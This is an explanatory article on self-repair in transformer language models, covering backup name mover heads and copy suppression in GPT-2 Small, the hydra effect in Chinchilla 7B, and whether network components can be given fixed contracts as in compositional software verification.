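# Self-repair and context-dependent roles in neural networks, and whether single components can have fixed specifications

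## Ablation, self-repair and component contracts: the background

Self-repair happens in a trained language model when a researcher removes one part of the network and later parts change their output, making up some of the loss. Researchers found it first in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and then in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They found it in both through ablation, which means disabling part of a network while it runs and recording what happens to the answer. Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network matter. Self-repair distorts the result because a model can perform almost as well without a part that matters a good deal.

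The same behaviour may make it hard to apply a method from software engineering to neural networks. To verify a large system without reasoning about all of it at once, engineers write a fixed specification, or contract, for each component, check each component against its own contract, and combine the results. A network component seems poorly suited to this method if its contribution depends on whether some other component is working. Whether it really is unsuitable depends on what the component does, which needs a fairly exact definition.

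### The transformer as a sum

A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens between text and logits in a form that the later work on self-repair took over. Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Then come the layers, in pairs: an attention layer, then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result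 back in. With z for the vector after a given pair of layers, and a and m for what the attention layer and the MLP layer put out:

z(new) = z(old) + a + m

This running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network do this. For instance, some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they cancel what they read. Later papers call this erasure.

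An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a value vector from the stream at each position, takes a weighted mix of the values from the current and earlier positions, multiplies the mix by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The weights (the attention pattern) come from matching a query vector at the current position against key vectors at the current and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from and what it carries across are separable. Both still depend on the contents of the stream, so anything an earlier component wrote can redirect a later head. Adding each head's output to the stream separately gives the same result as the joint computation that textbooks usually present, so it makes sense to study heads one at a time.

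An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count as a component anything that adds its output to the residual stream, including a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron. Layers contain heads and neurons, so anyone adding up contributions has to choose one level first to avoid counting the same contribution twice.

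One more step separates the final stream from the logits. The model normalises the stream, which means that it divides the vector by a measure of its own size. In the variant known as RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out in full, the divisor for a vector with d entries is

σ = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d)

The model then rescales each entry by a learned factor and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Write w for the direction of the correct answer, with the learned factors folded in, and C₁, C₂ and so on for the outputs of the components, counting the initial encoding of the token as one of them. Then

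logit of the answer = (1/σ) × (C₁·w + C₂·w + … + C_n·w)

Each product C·w measures how far a component's output points towards the answer. If we fix σ at its value from the ordinary run, the logit is a sum with one term per component. Otherwise the contributions are not quite separate, because σ depends on the whole stream and therefore on every component. GPT-2 uses an older variant, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry. Rushing and Nanda approximate it linearly around the given input, which gives the same decomposition. Both papers also subtract the average logit across the vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

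### Removing a component and measuring the damage

An ablation replaces a component's output, commonly in one of three ways. *Zero ablation* inserts a vector of zeros. *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average output over a batch of inputs, which keeps what the component always writes and discards what is specific to the current text. *Resample ablation* inserts the component's output from a run on a different text.

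The choice of ablation method affects the results. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can change the size of the residual stream considerably, which shifts σ and therefore every logit. Resample ablation inserts an output the component produces on other text, but the result depends on which text is used. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and saw results vary widely between them, so only the average is informative.

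To say what an ablation measures, McGrath and colleagues borrow the vocabulary of causal inference. They treat the network as a causal model in which every variable (each layer's output, say) is a function of the variables that feed it. To intervene on a variable is to replace its function with a constant, while all the other functions stay as they were. Researchers in most sciences have to guess at the causal model. Here they know it down to the last parameter and can intervene as often as they like. Three quantities follow, all for one particular input:

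- The **total effect** of an ablation is the change in the answer's logit when the component takes its new value and everything downstream responds.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the logit when the component takes its new value and every other component keeps the output it had in the ordinary run.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the component keeps its ordinary output and the others take their post-ablation values.

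A component can directly affect the next token only if it writes at the final position of the text. If it writes at an earlier position, an attention head must move its output to the final position. With σ fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because the logit is a sum.

Researchers also speak of the direct effect of a component in the intact network, meaning its term in the sum, or what its output adds directly to the answer's logit. If the replacement output adds nothing to that logit, the ablation removes this term, and the direct effect of the ablation is minus the direct effect of the component.

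One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. An ablation takes away the component's own push towards the answer, and it may also break later components that needed its output. Measurements on real models often come out the other way round: the logit falls by less than the component had been contributing. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair, for an attention head, as the gap:

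self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5. A resample ablation brings that to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. Suppose the logit falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

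If nothing downstream responded, the two changes would be equal and the measure would be zero. It can also exceed the head's original contribution, in which case the model does better on that token without the head than with it. And it can turn negative for a head that had been helping. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.7, the measure would be −0.2, and Rushing and Nanda would speak of downstream breakage. (For a head that had been pushing *against* the answer the signs reverse, and negative self-repair is what one would expect.)

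The measure is the part of the logit's change that the head's own term does not account for. A value of 0.3 could mean that one later head raised its contribution by 0.3, or that several raised theirs by a total of 0.5 while others that lost a useful input lowered theirs by 0.2. Some of it may not come from any component, because an ablation that shrinks the residual stream also shrinks σ, and dividing by a smaller σ amplifies the remaining logit. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the later components individually.

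### Contracts

A component's contract states an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output that holds whenever the assumption does. Champion and Tinelli (2015), in *Reactive Systems and the Lustre Language*, illustrate this with a stopwatch that has two buttons, toggle and reset, and outputs a count. The assumption is that nobody presses both buttons at once. The guarantees are that the count is never negative, that a reset sets it to zero, and that without a reset it rises by one at each tick while the watch is on and stays the same while the watch is off. The contract doesn't specify how the stopwatch does this, so an engineer could rebuild it from scratch, and every earlier result about the surrounding system would still hold as long as the new version met the same contract.

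Contracts become useful when one component feeds another. Suppose A feeds B, and A's guarantee implies B's assumption. Then B's guarantee holds in the combined system. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, a paper of 1994, give the rule in the notation of the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. The triple ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies φ, the system also satisfies ψ. A typical proof then has two premises and a conclusion:

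⟨true⟩ A ⟨φ⟩ and ⟨φ⟩ B ⟨ψ⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ A‖B ⟨ψ⟩

Here "true" means no assumption, and A‖B means A and B running together. The first premise concerns only A, and the second only B. This is local reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about a component from its own contract without examining the rest of the system.

The idea comes from research on programs that run in parallel. Computer scientists already had preconditions and postconditions for a program running by itself. If the preconditions hold at the start, the postconditions will hold at the end. These are not enough when other programs can act in the meantime. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process by a pair of assertions and derived the correctness of the network from those specifications. Their processes interact only by sending messages. Jones (1981), in *Development Methods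 for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*, addressed the harder case of parallel tasks that change the same variables. Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought the approach into temporal logic, the logic of statements about what holds always or eventually. Teaching slides by Giannakopoulou (2012) credit all three lines of work.

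Jones returned to the problem in a 1983 journal article, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. He argued that a specification should include a rely-condition, which limits what other processes may do to the shared variables, and a guarantee-condition, which limits what this process may do to them. One of his examples is a search for the first entry in an array that has some property. Several tasks each search their own portion of the array, and all can write to a shared variable t, which holds the lowest matching position found so far. Each task relies on its portion of the array staying unchanged and on t never rising. Each guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position whose entry has the property. The tasks can work together because each task's guarantee implies what the others rely on. Once a designer has proved this, separate programmers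 can write the tasks without consulting one another.

In earlier methods, developers proved each finished component correct separately and only then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones objected that this check comes too late, because a failure could reveal a false assumption that developers had already built on. He also made clear that if something violates a contract's assumption, the specification places no constraint on the component's behaviour.

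This work makes larger systems practical to verify. As Grumberg and Long explain, the number of joint states generally grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes. Ten processes with ten states each can have up to ten billion joint states, but checking them separately involves only a hundred states in total, plus the work of matching guarantees to assumptions. In *Contract-based Compositional Verification of Infinite-State Reactive Systems*, Tinelli (2018) reports a realistic example, the autopilot logic in a NASA model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. Analysing the whole subsystem at once had not succeeded after several hours, whereas the analysis with contracts finished in under two minutes.

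Tinelli's team had to write those contracts, however, and guessed most of them by trial and error. They also needed extra contracts to keep non-linear arithmetic out of the analysis, and a transformer has such arithmetic in every layer. A contract is normally simpler than the component it describes, which makes the analysis fast. It also normally permits behaviour that the component never shows, so the analysis can find a failure that the real system never produces. The remedy is to tighten the contract or look inside the component.

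In a transformer, a contract for an attention head would assume something about the residual stream the head reads and guarantee something about the vector it writes. This is easier than Jones's problem in one respect, because information within a single run flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so no two components depend on each other. But the residual stream is a shared variable of the sort Jones had in mind. Suppose head A's contract guarantees at least one unit of output along some direction, and the contract of a later head B assumes at least one unit there. A's guarantee does not imply B's assumption, since a component in between may erase part of what A wrote. The proof also needs a guarantee from everything else that writes to the stream before B, much as each of Jones's tasks must guarantee that it never raises t.

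### Function and role

Self-repair seems to threaten this approach, but much of the threat comes from confusing a component's function with its role. Its *function* is the input-output map that its weights fix, and its *role* is what it contributes to the model's answer in a given context. The role can change while the model runs, even though the function does not.

An invented case with Rushing and Nanda's numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a head contributes x to the answer's logit, and a single later component responds by contributing 0.4 − 0.6x. In the intact network x is 0.5, so the later component contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Ablating the head sets x to 0, which raises the later component's contribution to 0.4. The logit falls by 0.2 rather than 0.5, so self-repair is 0.3. Judged by its contribution, the later component has become four times as important, but it computes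 the same function, 0.4 − 0.6x, before and after the ablation. The same is true of real ablations. In the causal model of McGrath and colleagues, the intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others untouched, so every downstream change comes from an unchanged function receiving a new input.

Software engineers routinely write contracts for components whose roles change. For example, when neither button on a two-button stopwatch is pressed, the stopwatch may count or stand still, depending on what happened earlier. Champion and Tinelli describe each case as a mode, which pairs a requirement with a result. In one mode, if there is no reset and the watch is on, the count goes up by one. Together, the modes form a single contract, which stays the same whichever mode is active.

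A component whose role changes can still have a fixed contract, because a full description of its function is already one. That contract has no assumption and the strongest possible guarantee, and self-repair cannot break it. However, it is useless for verification because it is as complicated as the component itself. The harder question is whether a component has a contract that is much simpler than its weights but still strong enough to support a conclusion about the model's answer, under an assumption that the rest of the network can be shown to meet. Ablation makes this last condition in particular harder to meet, because removing a component also removes its guarantee. By Jones's convention, any later contract that assumed this guarantee then requires nothing of the later component, on exactly the run in which that component starts to compensate.

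## Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough for researchers to test one at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that complete one kind of sentence. They discovered self-repair by accident when they disabled the three heads that appeared to produce the answer and the model still answered almost as well as before.

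### The task and the circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. If w is the direction of "Mary" minus the direction of "John", this difference is also a sum with one term per component. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

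Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced these steps to a circuit of 26 heads (a circuit is a part of the network responsible for some behaviour). Heads are usually written as layer.head, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

The circuit first detects the repeated name at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. *Induction heads* supply the same position indirectly, using information from *previous token heads*. The previous token heads record the name "John" at the word after its first occurrence, and the induction heads then attend to that word.

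At the end of the prompt, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up this information, and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to "John". The signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the two parts separately, the logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t. Here p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is inverted, while t is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name.

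Three *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then produce the answer. With "John" inhibited, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed each head's output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

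Two *negative name mover heads* (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Knocking out the name movers

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, while keeping all other heads' outputs unchanged. The MLP layers could still respond to the replacement, so this measures slightly more than the head's strictly direct effect.

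Most classes in the circuit contained several heads that behaved similarly. To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known ones at once, using averages over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserved the sentence's grammar and the information that a name should come next, but removed the information about which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

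They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. One negative name mover, head 10.7, now pushed towards the answer, and the other pushed against it less than before. Several other heads that had previously pushed slightly towards the answer were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them *backup name mover heads*.

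The name suggests eight identical spares, but in the intact model these heads behave in four different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | attend and write much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | attends more to the first "John" and copies it |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" and writes against it |

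Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be responding to the loss of the name movers. They are in layer 9, alongside name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, so nothing a name mover writes can reach these two, and their outputs are the same with and without the knockout. They made the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, regardless of how much of that effect was there before.

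For the other six heads, the knockout seems to refute an obvious contract, "this head is inactive on this task". The contract assumes that the text is a prompt of this kind and guarantees that the head adds next to nothing to the logit difference. This guarantee fails after the knockout, even though the text is unchanged.

Specifying a backup name mover head by what it does on a task doesn't permit local reasoning, because the specification assumes something about the prompt rather than about the residual stream that the head reads. The prompt determines that stream only if every earlier component works normally. If we add the condition that the name movers have written their usual output, the specification may hold, but it no longer covers what the head does when the name movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues' result therefore rules out specifying a head by the task alone, but the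 head may still have a fixed specification in terms of what it reads.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers turned out to have a fairly simple specification of this kind. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and found that it does mostly one thing. The phrase "All's fair in love and" illustrates the process:

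1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. Here they predict a second "love".
2. Head 10.7 matches this prediction against the text and attends back to the first "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

On the indirect object task, the name movers write the prediction "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. If the name movers write nothing, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, which offsets part of the drop in the logit. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with output from prompts with unrelated names. The negative heads had attended more to the indirect object than to the subject, but the replacement shrank the gap between the two attention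 weights to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

The same process connects the two negative heads. Head 10.7 normally suppresses the predicted token first, leaving less for head 11.10 to suppress. When a researcher ablates 10.7, the model still predicts the token strongly, and 11.10 suppresses it more. Here self-repair restores suppression of the predicted token, so it may push the model further from the right answer.

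To show that copy suppression is built into the weights, McDougall and colleagues tested the head's output and attention halves separately. For the output half, they assumed that the head attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For the attention half, they gave the head a query consisting only of the prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to that token. Many of the tokens that escape suppression are function words such as "of" and "the".

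They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They removed everything from the head except copy suppression: it could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. With D for the average distance between the altered model's predictions and the intact model's (they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), the share explained is

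1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect mean-ablated)

The two restrictions preserved 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. When McDougall and colleagues instead measured the absolute change in the model's loss on each token, the share fell to 45%. The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, for which copy suppression is not the proposed explanation. Head 10.7 scored highest, but some of its 76.9% reflects how lenient the test is.

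Stated as a contract, the finding might be that if the stream predicts a token that occurs earlier in the text, and the token is not a function word, the head lowers that token's logit. Unlike "inactive on this task", this statement covers both the intact and the damaged model, although the stream predicts the token less strongly in the damaged one. But a contract has to hold in all cases, and this statement holds only in most. It also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when or how strongly the suppression operates. Proving that the model answers "Mary" would require an upper limit on the suppression, because on this task it works against the right answer.

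McDougall and colleagues also calculated how much of the self-repair on this task comes from the negative heads. Suppose a downstream component c contributes x_c to the logit difference in the intact model and y_c after the ablation of the name movers. Then its share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all downstream components. The two negative heads together account for 39%, almost all of it through copy suppression. Their function stays the same throughout, and they simply have less to act on.

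Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair arises from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so pushes the model to learn to work without them. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. At least this form of self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still strengthen it. Models may learn copy suppression because it corrects overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, removing only the direct effect of head 10.7 changes the model from slightly overconfident overall to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this benefit might be incidental to the reason the head formed.

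### What the backup heads respond to

The rest of the self-repair comes from other downstream components, including the backup heads. When a name mover has copied a name, negative heads attend to that name more and lower its logit, whereas backup heads, which raise the logits of names they attend to, attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and both reversals raise the right answer's logit. McDougall and colleagues found signs of this in the weights by calculating how the name movers' output would affect later heads' attention across 141 names.

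A more promising contract for a backup head would be "this head moves a name when none has been moved". The assumption is that a name should come next and no earlier head has supplied one, and the guarantee is that the backup head supplies it. The knockout fits this contract because it creates the assumed situation.

Rushing and Nanda report two observations that also fit the conditional contract, though they give no figures for either. First, the backup heads moved names in ordinary text without any ablation. This refutes any account on which the heads are spares that work only when something is broken. It is consistent with the conditional contract as long as no earlier head had already moved the name in those cases. Second, when Rushing and Nanda replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names on the indirect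 object task as well.

This second experiment shows that the backup heads can do the name movers' job when given the same input. They normally receive a different input because the components in between have written to the residual stream. But as Rushing and Nanda note, the experiment amounts to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, so it does not establish which missing output causes the effect. They read the result as some support for the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer refines a running guess at the next token.

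McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads respond to the absence of the correct name's direction from the stream. If they did, a single dot product with the direction of "Mary" would be enough to check the contract's assumption that "no name has been moved". The researchers edited the changes that the ablation caused in the queries of later heads, keeping only the part along the name's direction in one version and everything except that part in another. For most backup heads, removing the name's direction made little difference, so the signal that controls them must lie largely elsewhere in the stream.

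A further experiment by McDougall and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added increasing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to what the later heads read. The part of that output along the name's direction was enough by itself to increase the negative heads' attention to the name, but it did not produce the expected fall in the backup heads' attention. Even the negative heads depend partly on something other than the name's direction, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

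This refutes the simple version of the conditional contract, in which the assumption is about the name's direction. It doesn't refute the general version, but nobody can use that version yet because nobody knows which property of the residual stream shows that a name has been moved.

The contract also doesn't stop a backup head from moving a name that another head has already moved, because it only covers cases where no name has been moved. In the intact model, four of Wang and colleagues' backup heads resemble name movers while the name movers are active. Ruling this out would take a second clause about what the head does when a name has already been moved. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) re-measured heads in this circuit and gives some idea of what that clause would contain. Of the ten heads that the paper's intervention could reach, seven were counterweights,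 meaning that their contribution already fell as the upstream signal grew in the undamaged model.

### The circuit on altered prompts

Ablation changes a component's input by damaging the network, while a different prompt changes it and leaves the network intact. Altered prompts are therefore a fairer test of a specification, because a model in use will process unusual sentences but will rarely lose three attention heads.

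Wang and colleagues ran one such test themselves. The circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, which repeats the right name as well. The model now preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference dropped to 1.23. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. (Performance varies with the choice of prompts in general. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 Small on its own set, although some of the gap from 99.3% could come from a stricter definition of success.)

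Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took this further by testing the circuit as well as the full model. They used prompts that mention the right name twice or three times, and the wrong name twice. Discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output on such prompts, so a circuit that follows the three steps ought to fail. Instead, it did better than the model it was meant to explain:

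| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

*Average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.*

The original circuit does well because of how researchers test circuits. To run a circuit by itself, they mean-ablate every path outside it. On the original prompts, the second "John" is the only mention of a name with an important path into the duplicate token heads, so that is the only such path in the circuit. On the altered prompts, the test therefore cuts off the second "Mary", and the circuit detects only the repetition of "John", which is enough to identify "Mary" as the answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

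The full model includes the paths from the second "Mary" that the isolated circuit leaves out. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, whereas in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why the model still tends to get the answer right. When Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the additional mentions of "Mary", the circuit's logit difference dropped to about 77% of the full model's with two mentions and 79% with three. The restored circuits used the same 26 heads as the original, but the number of connections rose from 110 to 120 with two mentions and 130 with three.

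Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well. The result is more mixed for contracts, because it depends on how one describes a head. "Head 8.6 turns the name movers away from the subject" is true on the original prompts but fails when three words are added. "Head 8.6 turns the name movers away from repeated names" fits both kinds of prompt. The two descriptions are equivalent on the original prompts, because the subject is the only repeated name.

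But the broader description is not enough for the whole class. Both names are repeated in the altered prompts, so repetition cannot be why heads 7.3 and 7.9 prefer "John". Some of the difference may come from word order. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to previous token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appears first. A contract for the S-inhibition heads that predicted the model's answer would have to account for the order of the names, even though the three-step algorithm does not depend on it.

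## The hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 Small's backup heads in a model about fifty times larger, a member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with roughly 7 billion parameters. This suggests that the behaviour is not peculiar to one small model and one kind of sentence. The researchers had set out to automate ablation studies, and began examining how the network's computations changed as they removed parts of it. When they removed one set of attention heads, others became more important, so they named the behaviour after the Hydra, the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. They admit that the name is inexact, since sometimes only one head becomes more important, and on average the replacement is weaker than the original.

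### Ablating every layer

The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues built in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test methods for changing the facts a model has learned. Each entry contains a subject, a relation, the true object and a false but plausible one. McGrath and colleagues used only the subject and the relation, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", for the model to complete with "baseball". They used 1,209 prompts, while the full dataset has 21,919 entries, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). These were probably the prompts that the model could complete correctly, so the results describe how it recalls facts it has learned.

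The model has 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. For every prompt and every part, the experiment went as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer on the answer's logit. (The "answer" is whichever token the intact model ranks highest.)
2. Replace one layer's output at the final position with its output on a different prompt, and let everything downstream respond.
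3. Record the direct effect of each layer again, and compare.
4. Repeat with patches from 15 other prompts and average the results.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because nobody had established the right unit of analysis. They acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse.

McGrath et al. expected each ablation's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures barely correlated outside the late layers.

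The exceptions were the layers at the two ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected of layers that prepare information for later ones. The last few layers had only a direct effect, since few layers come after them to respond.

### Which layers compensate

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer. The contributions of the other downstream attention layers barely changed.

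By contrast, many of the late MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as erasure. A negative contribution alone does not show erasure, because an earlier component could be driving both the attention layer's push towards the answer and the MLP's push against it. Rushing and Nanda reserve the term for cases with a causal link between the two. The ablation is evidence of such a link, because it directly changed only the attention layer's output, and the MLP's push shrank.

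To see whether the examples were typical, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect over all downstream layers:

compensation = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers)

This sum leaves out any self-repair from the final normalisation. McGrath and colleagues then plotted compensation against the ablated layer's original direct effect for all 1,209 prompts and fitted a straight line for each layer. The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. At middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit.

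The variance explained (92%) measures how predictable the compensation is, and the slope (70%) measures how large it is. If every ablation triggered compensation of exactly one tenth of the lost contribution, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the model would still lose nine tenths of that contribution.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the hydra effect, but their own breakdown shows that at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from MLP layers that erase less. The figure is therefore good evidence about erasure but very little evidence that one attention layer compensates for another. Attention accounts for much more of the response when the ablated layer is early. The MLPs' share grows as the ablated layer gets later, and by layer 22 they are already the better predictor. A shortage of later attention layers can't explain this shift, because the number of remaining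 MLP layers falls at the same rate.

### Two mechanisms in one equation

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how differently two networks can work and still give the same result under ablation. Let u be the input, and let an upstream component pass it on unchanged, so that x = u. A downstream component reads both and adds f(x, u). The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

An ablation sets x to 0. McGrath and colleagues asked which functions f would keep y the same, and gave two answers:

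- *Erasure:* f = −x.
- *Self-repair:* f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

They use "self-repair" more narrowly here than Rushing and Nanda do, for a component that takes over the job. "Takeover" is a less ambiguous name for it. With u = 2, the two cases work out like this:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
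| Takeover, ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the output stays the same and the downstream contribution rises by 2, so Rushing and Nanda's measure, Δlogit − ΔDE, is 0 − (−2) = 2. But under takeover the output depends on having one of the two components, whereas under erasure the upstream component had no net influence on the output, so there was nothing to repair. Only the downstream contribution in the intact model, which is −2 for erasure and 0 for takeover, distinguishes the cases.

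The downstream component needs only x to erase, but to take over it needs to get u by a route that avoids x, because an ablated x contains no information about u. In the Chinchilla model, layer 20 would have to get evidence for "baseball" from somewhere other than layer 18's output at the final position. It may well be able to, since the ablation left the earlier positions in the text unchanged.

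Real compensation is partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that contributes x and a later one that contributes −0.7x. Together they contribute 0.3x, so removing the upstream component reduces the total by 0.3x rather than x. The matching takeover function would be 0.7(u − x), where u is the upstream component's output in the intact model. It contributes nothing in the intact model, where x = u, and 0.7u after the ablation, where x = 0, so the total again falls by 0.3u.

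Written out, the two functions are −0.7x and 0.7u − 0.7x. They depend on x in the same way and differ only by 0.7u, which the ablation doesn't change. The slope that McGrath and colleagues fitted therefore doesn't distinguish erasure from takeover either, which is why their separate figures for attention and MLP layers matter.

The gradual version of takeover also has no switch, unlike the original. At full strength it is f = u − x, which matches the switching version at x = u and x = 0. Ablating to zero compares only those two points, so it can't distinguish the two versions. Ahmad and colleagues tested for the difference by varying the upstream signal in steps, and found mostly gradual responses that were already present in the intact model.

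### The dropout explanation

Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 Small acquired its backup heads through dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model also compensated, although Google DeepMind trained it without any form of dropout. It didn't even use layer dropout or stochastic depth, the variants closest to what the experimenters did because they skip whole layers.

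McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis, but they have disproved only its general form, which holds that self-repair requires dropout. Dropout could still have contributed to the particular heads in GPT-2 Small. Settling that would require comparing two copies of GPT-2 Small, one trained with dropout and one without, because Chinchilla 7B and GPT-2 Small also differ in size, data and architecture.

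There is some evidence that dropout may reduce one kind of cancelling rather than increase it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other without any ablation in five of seven model families. They suggest that dropout may explain the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi, but two families are weak evidence.

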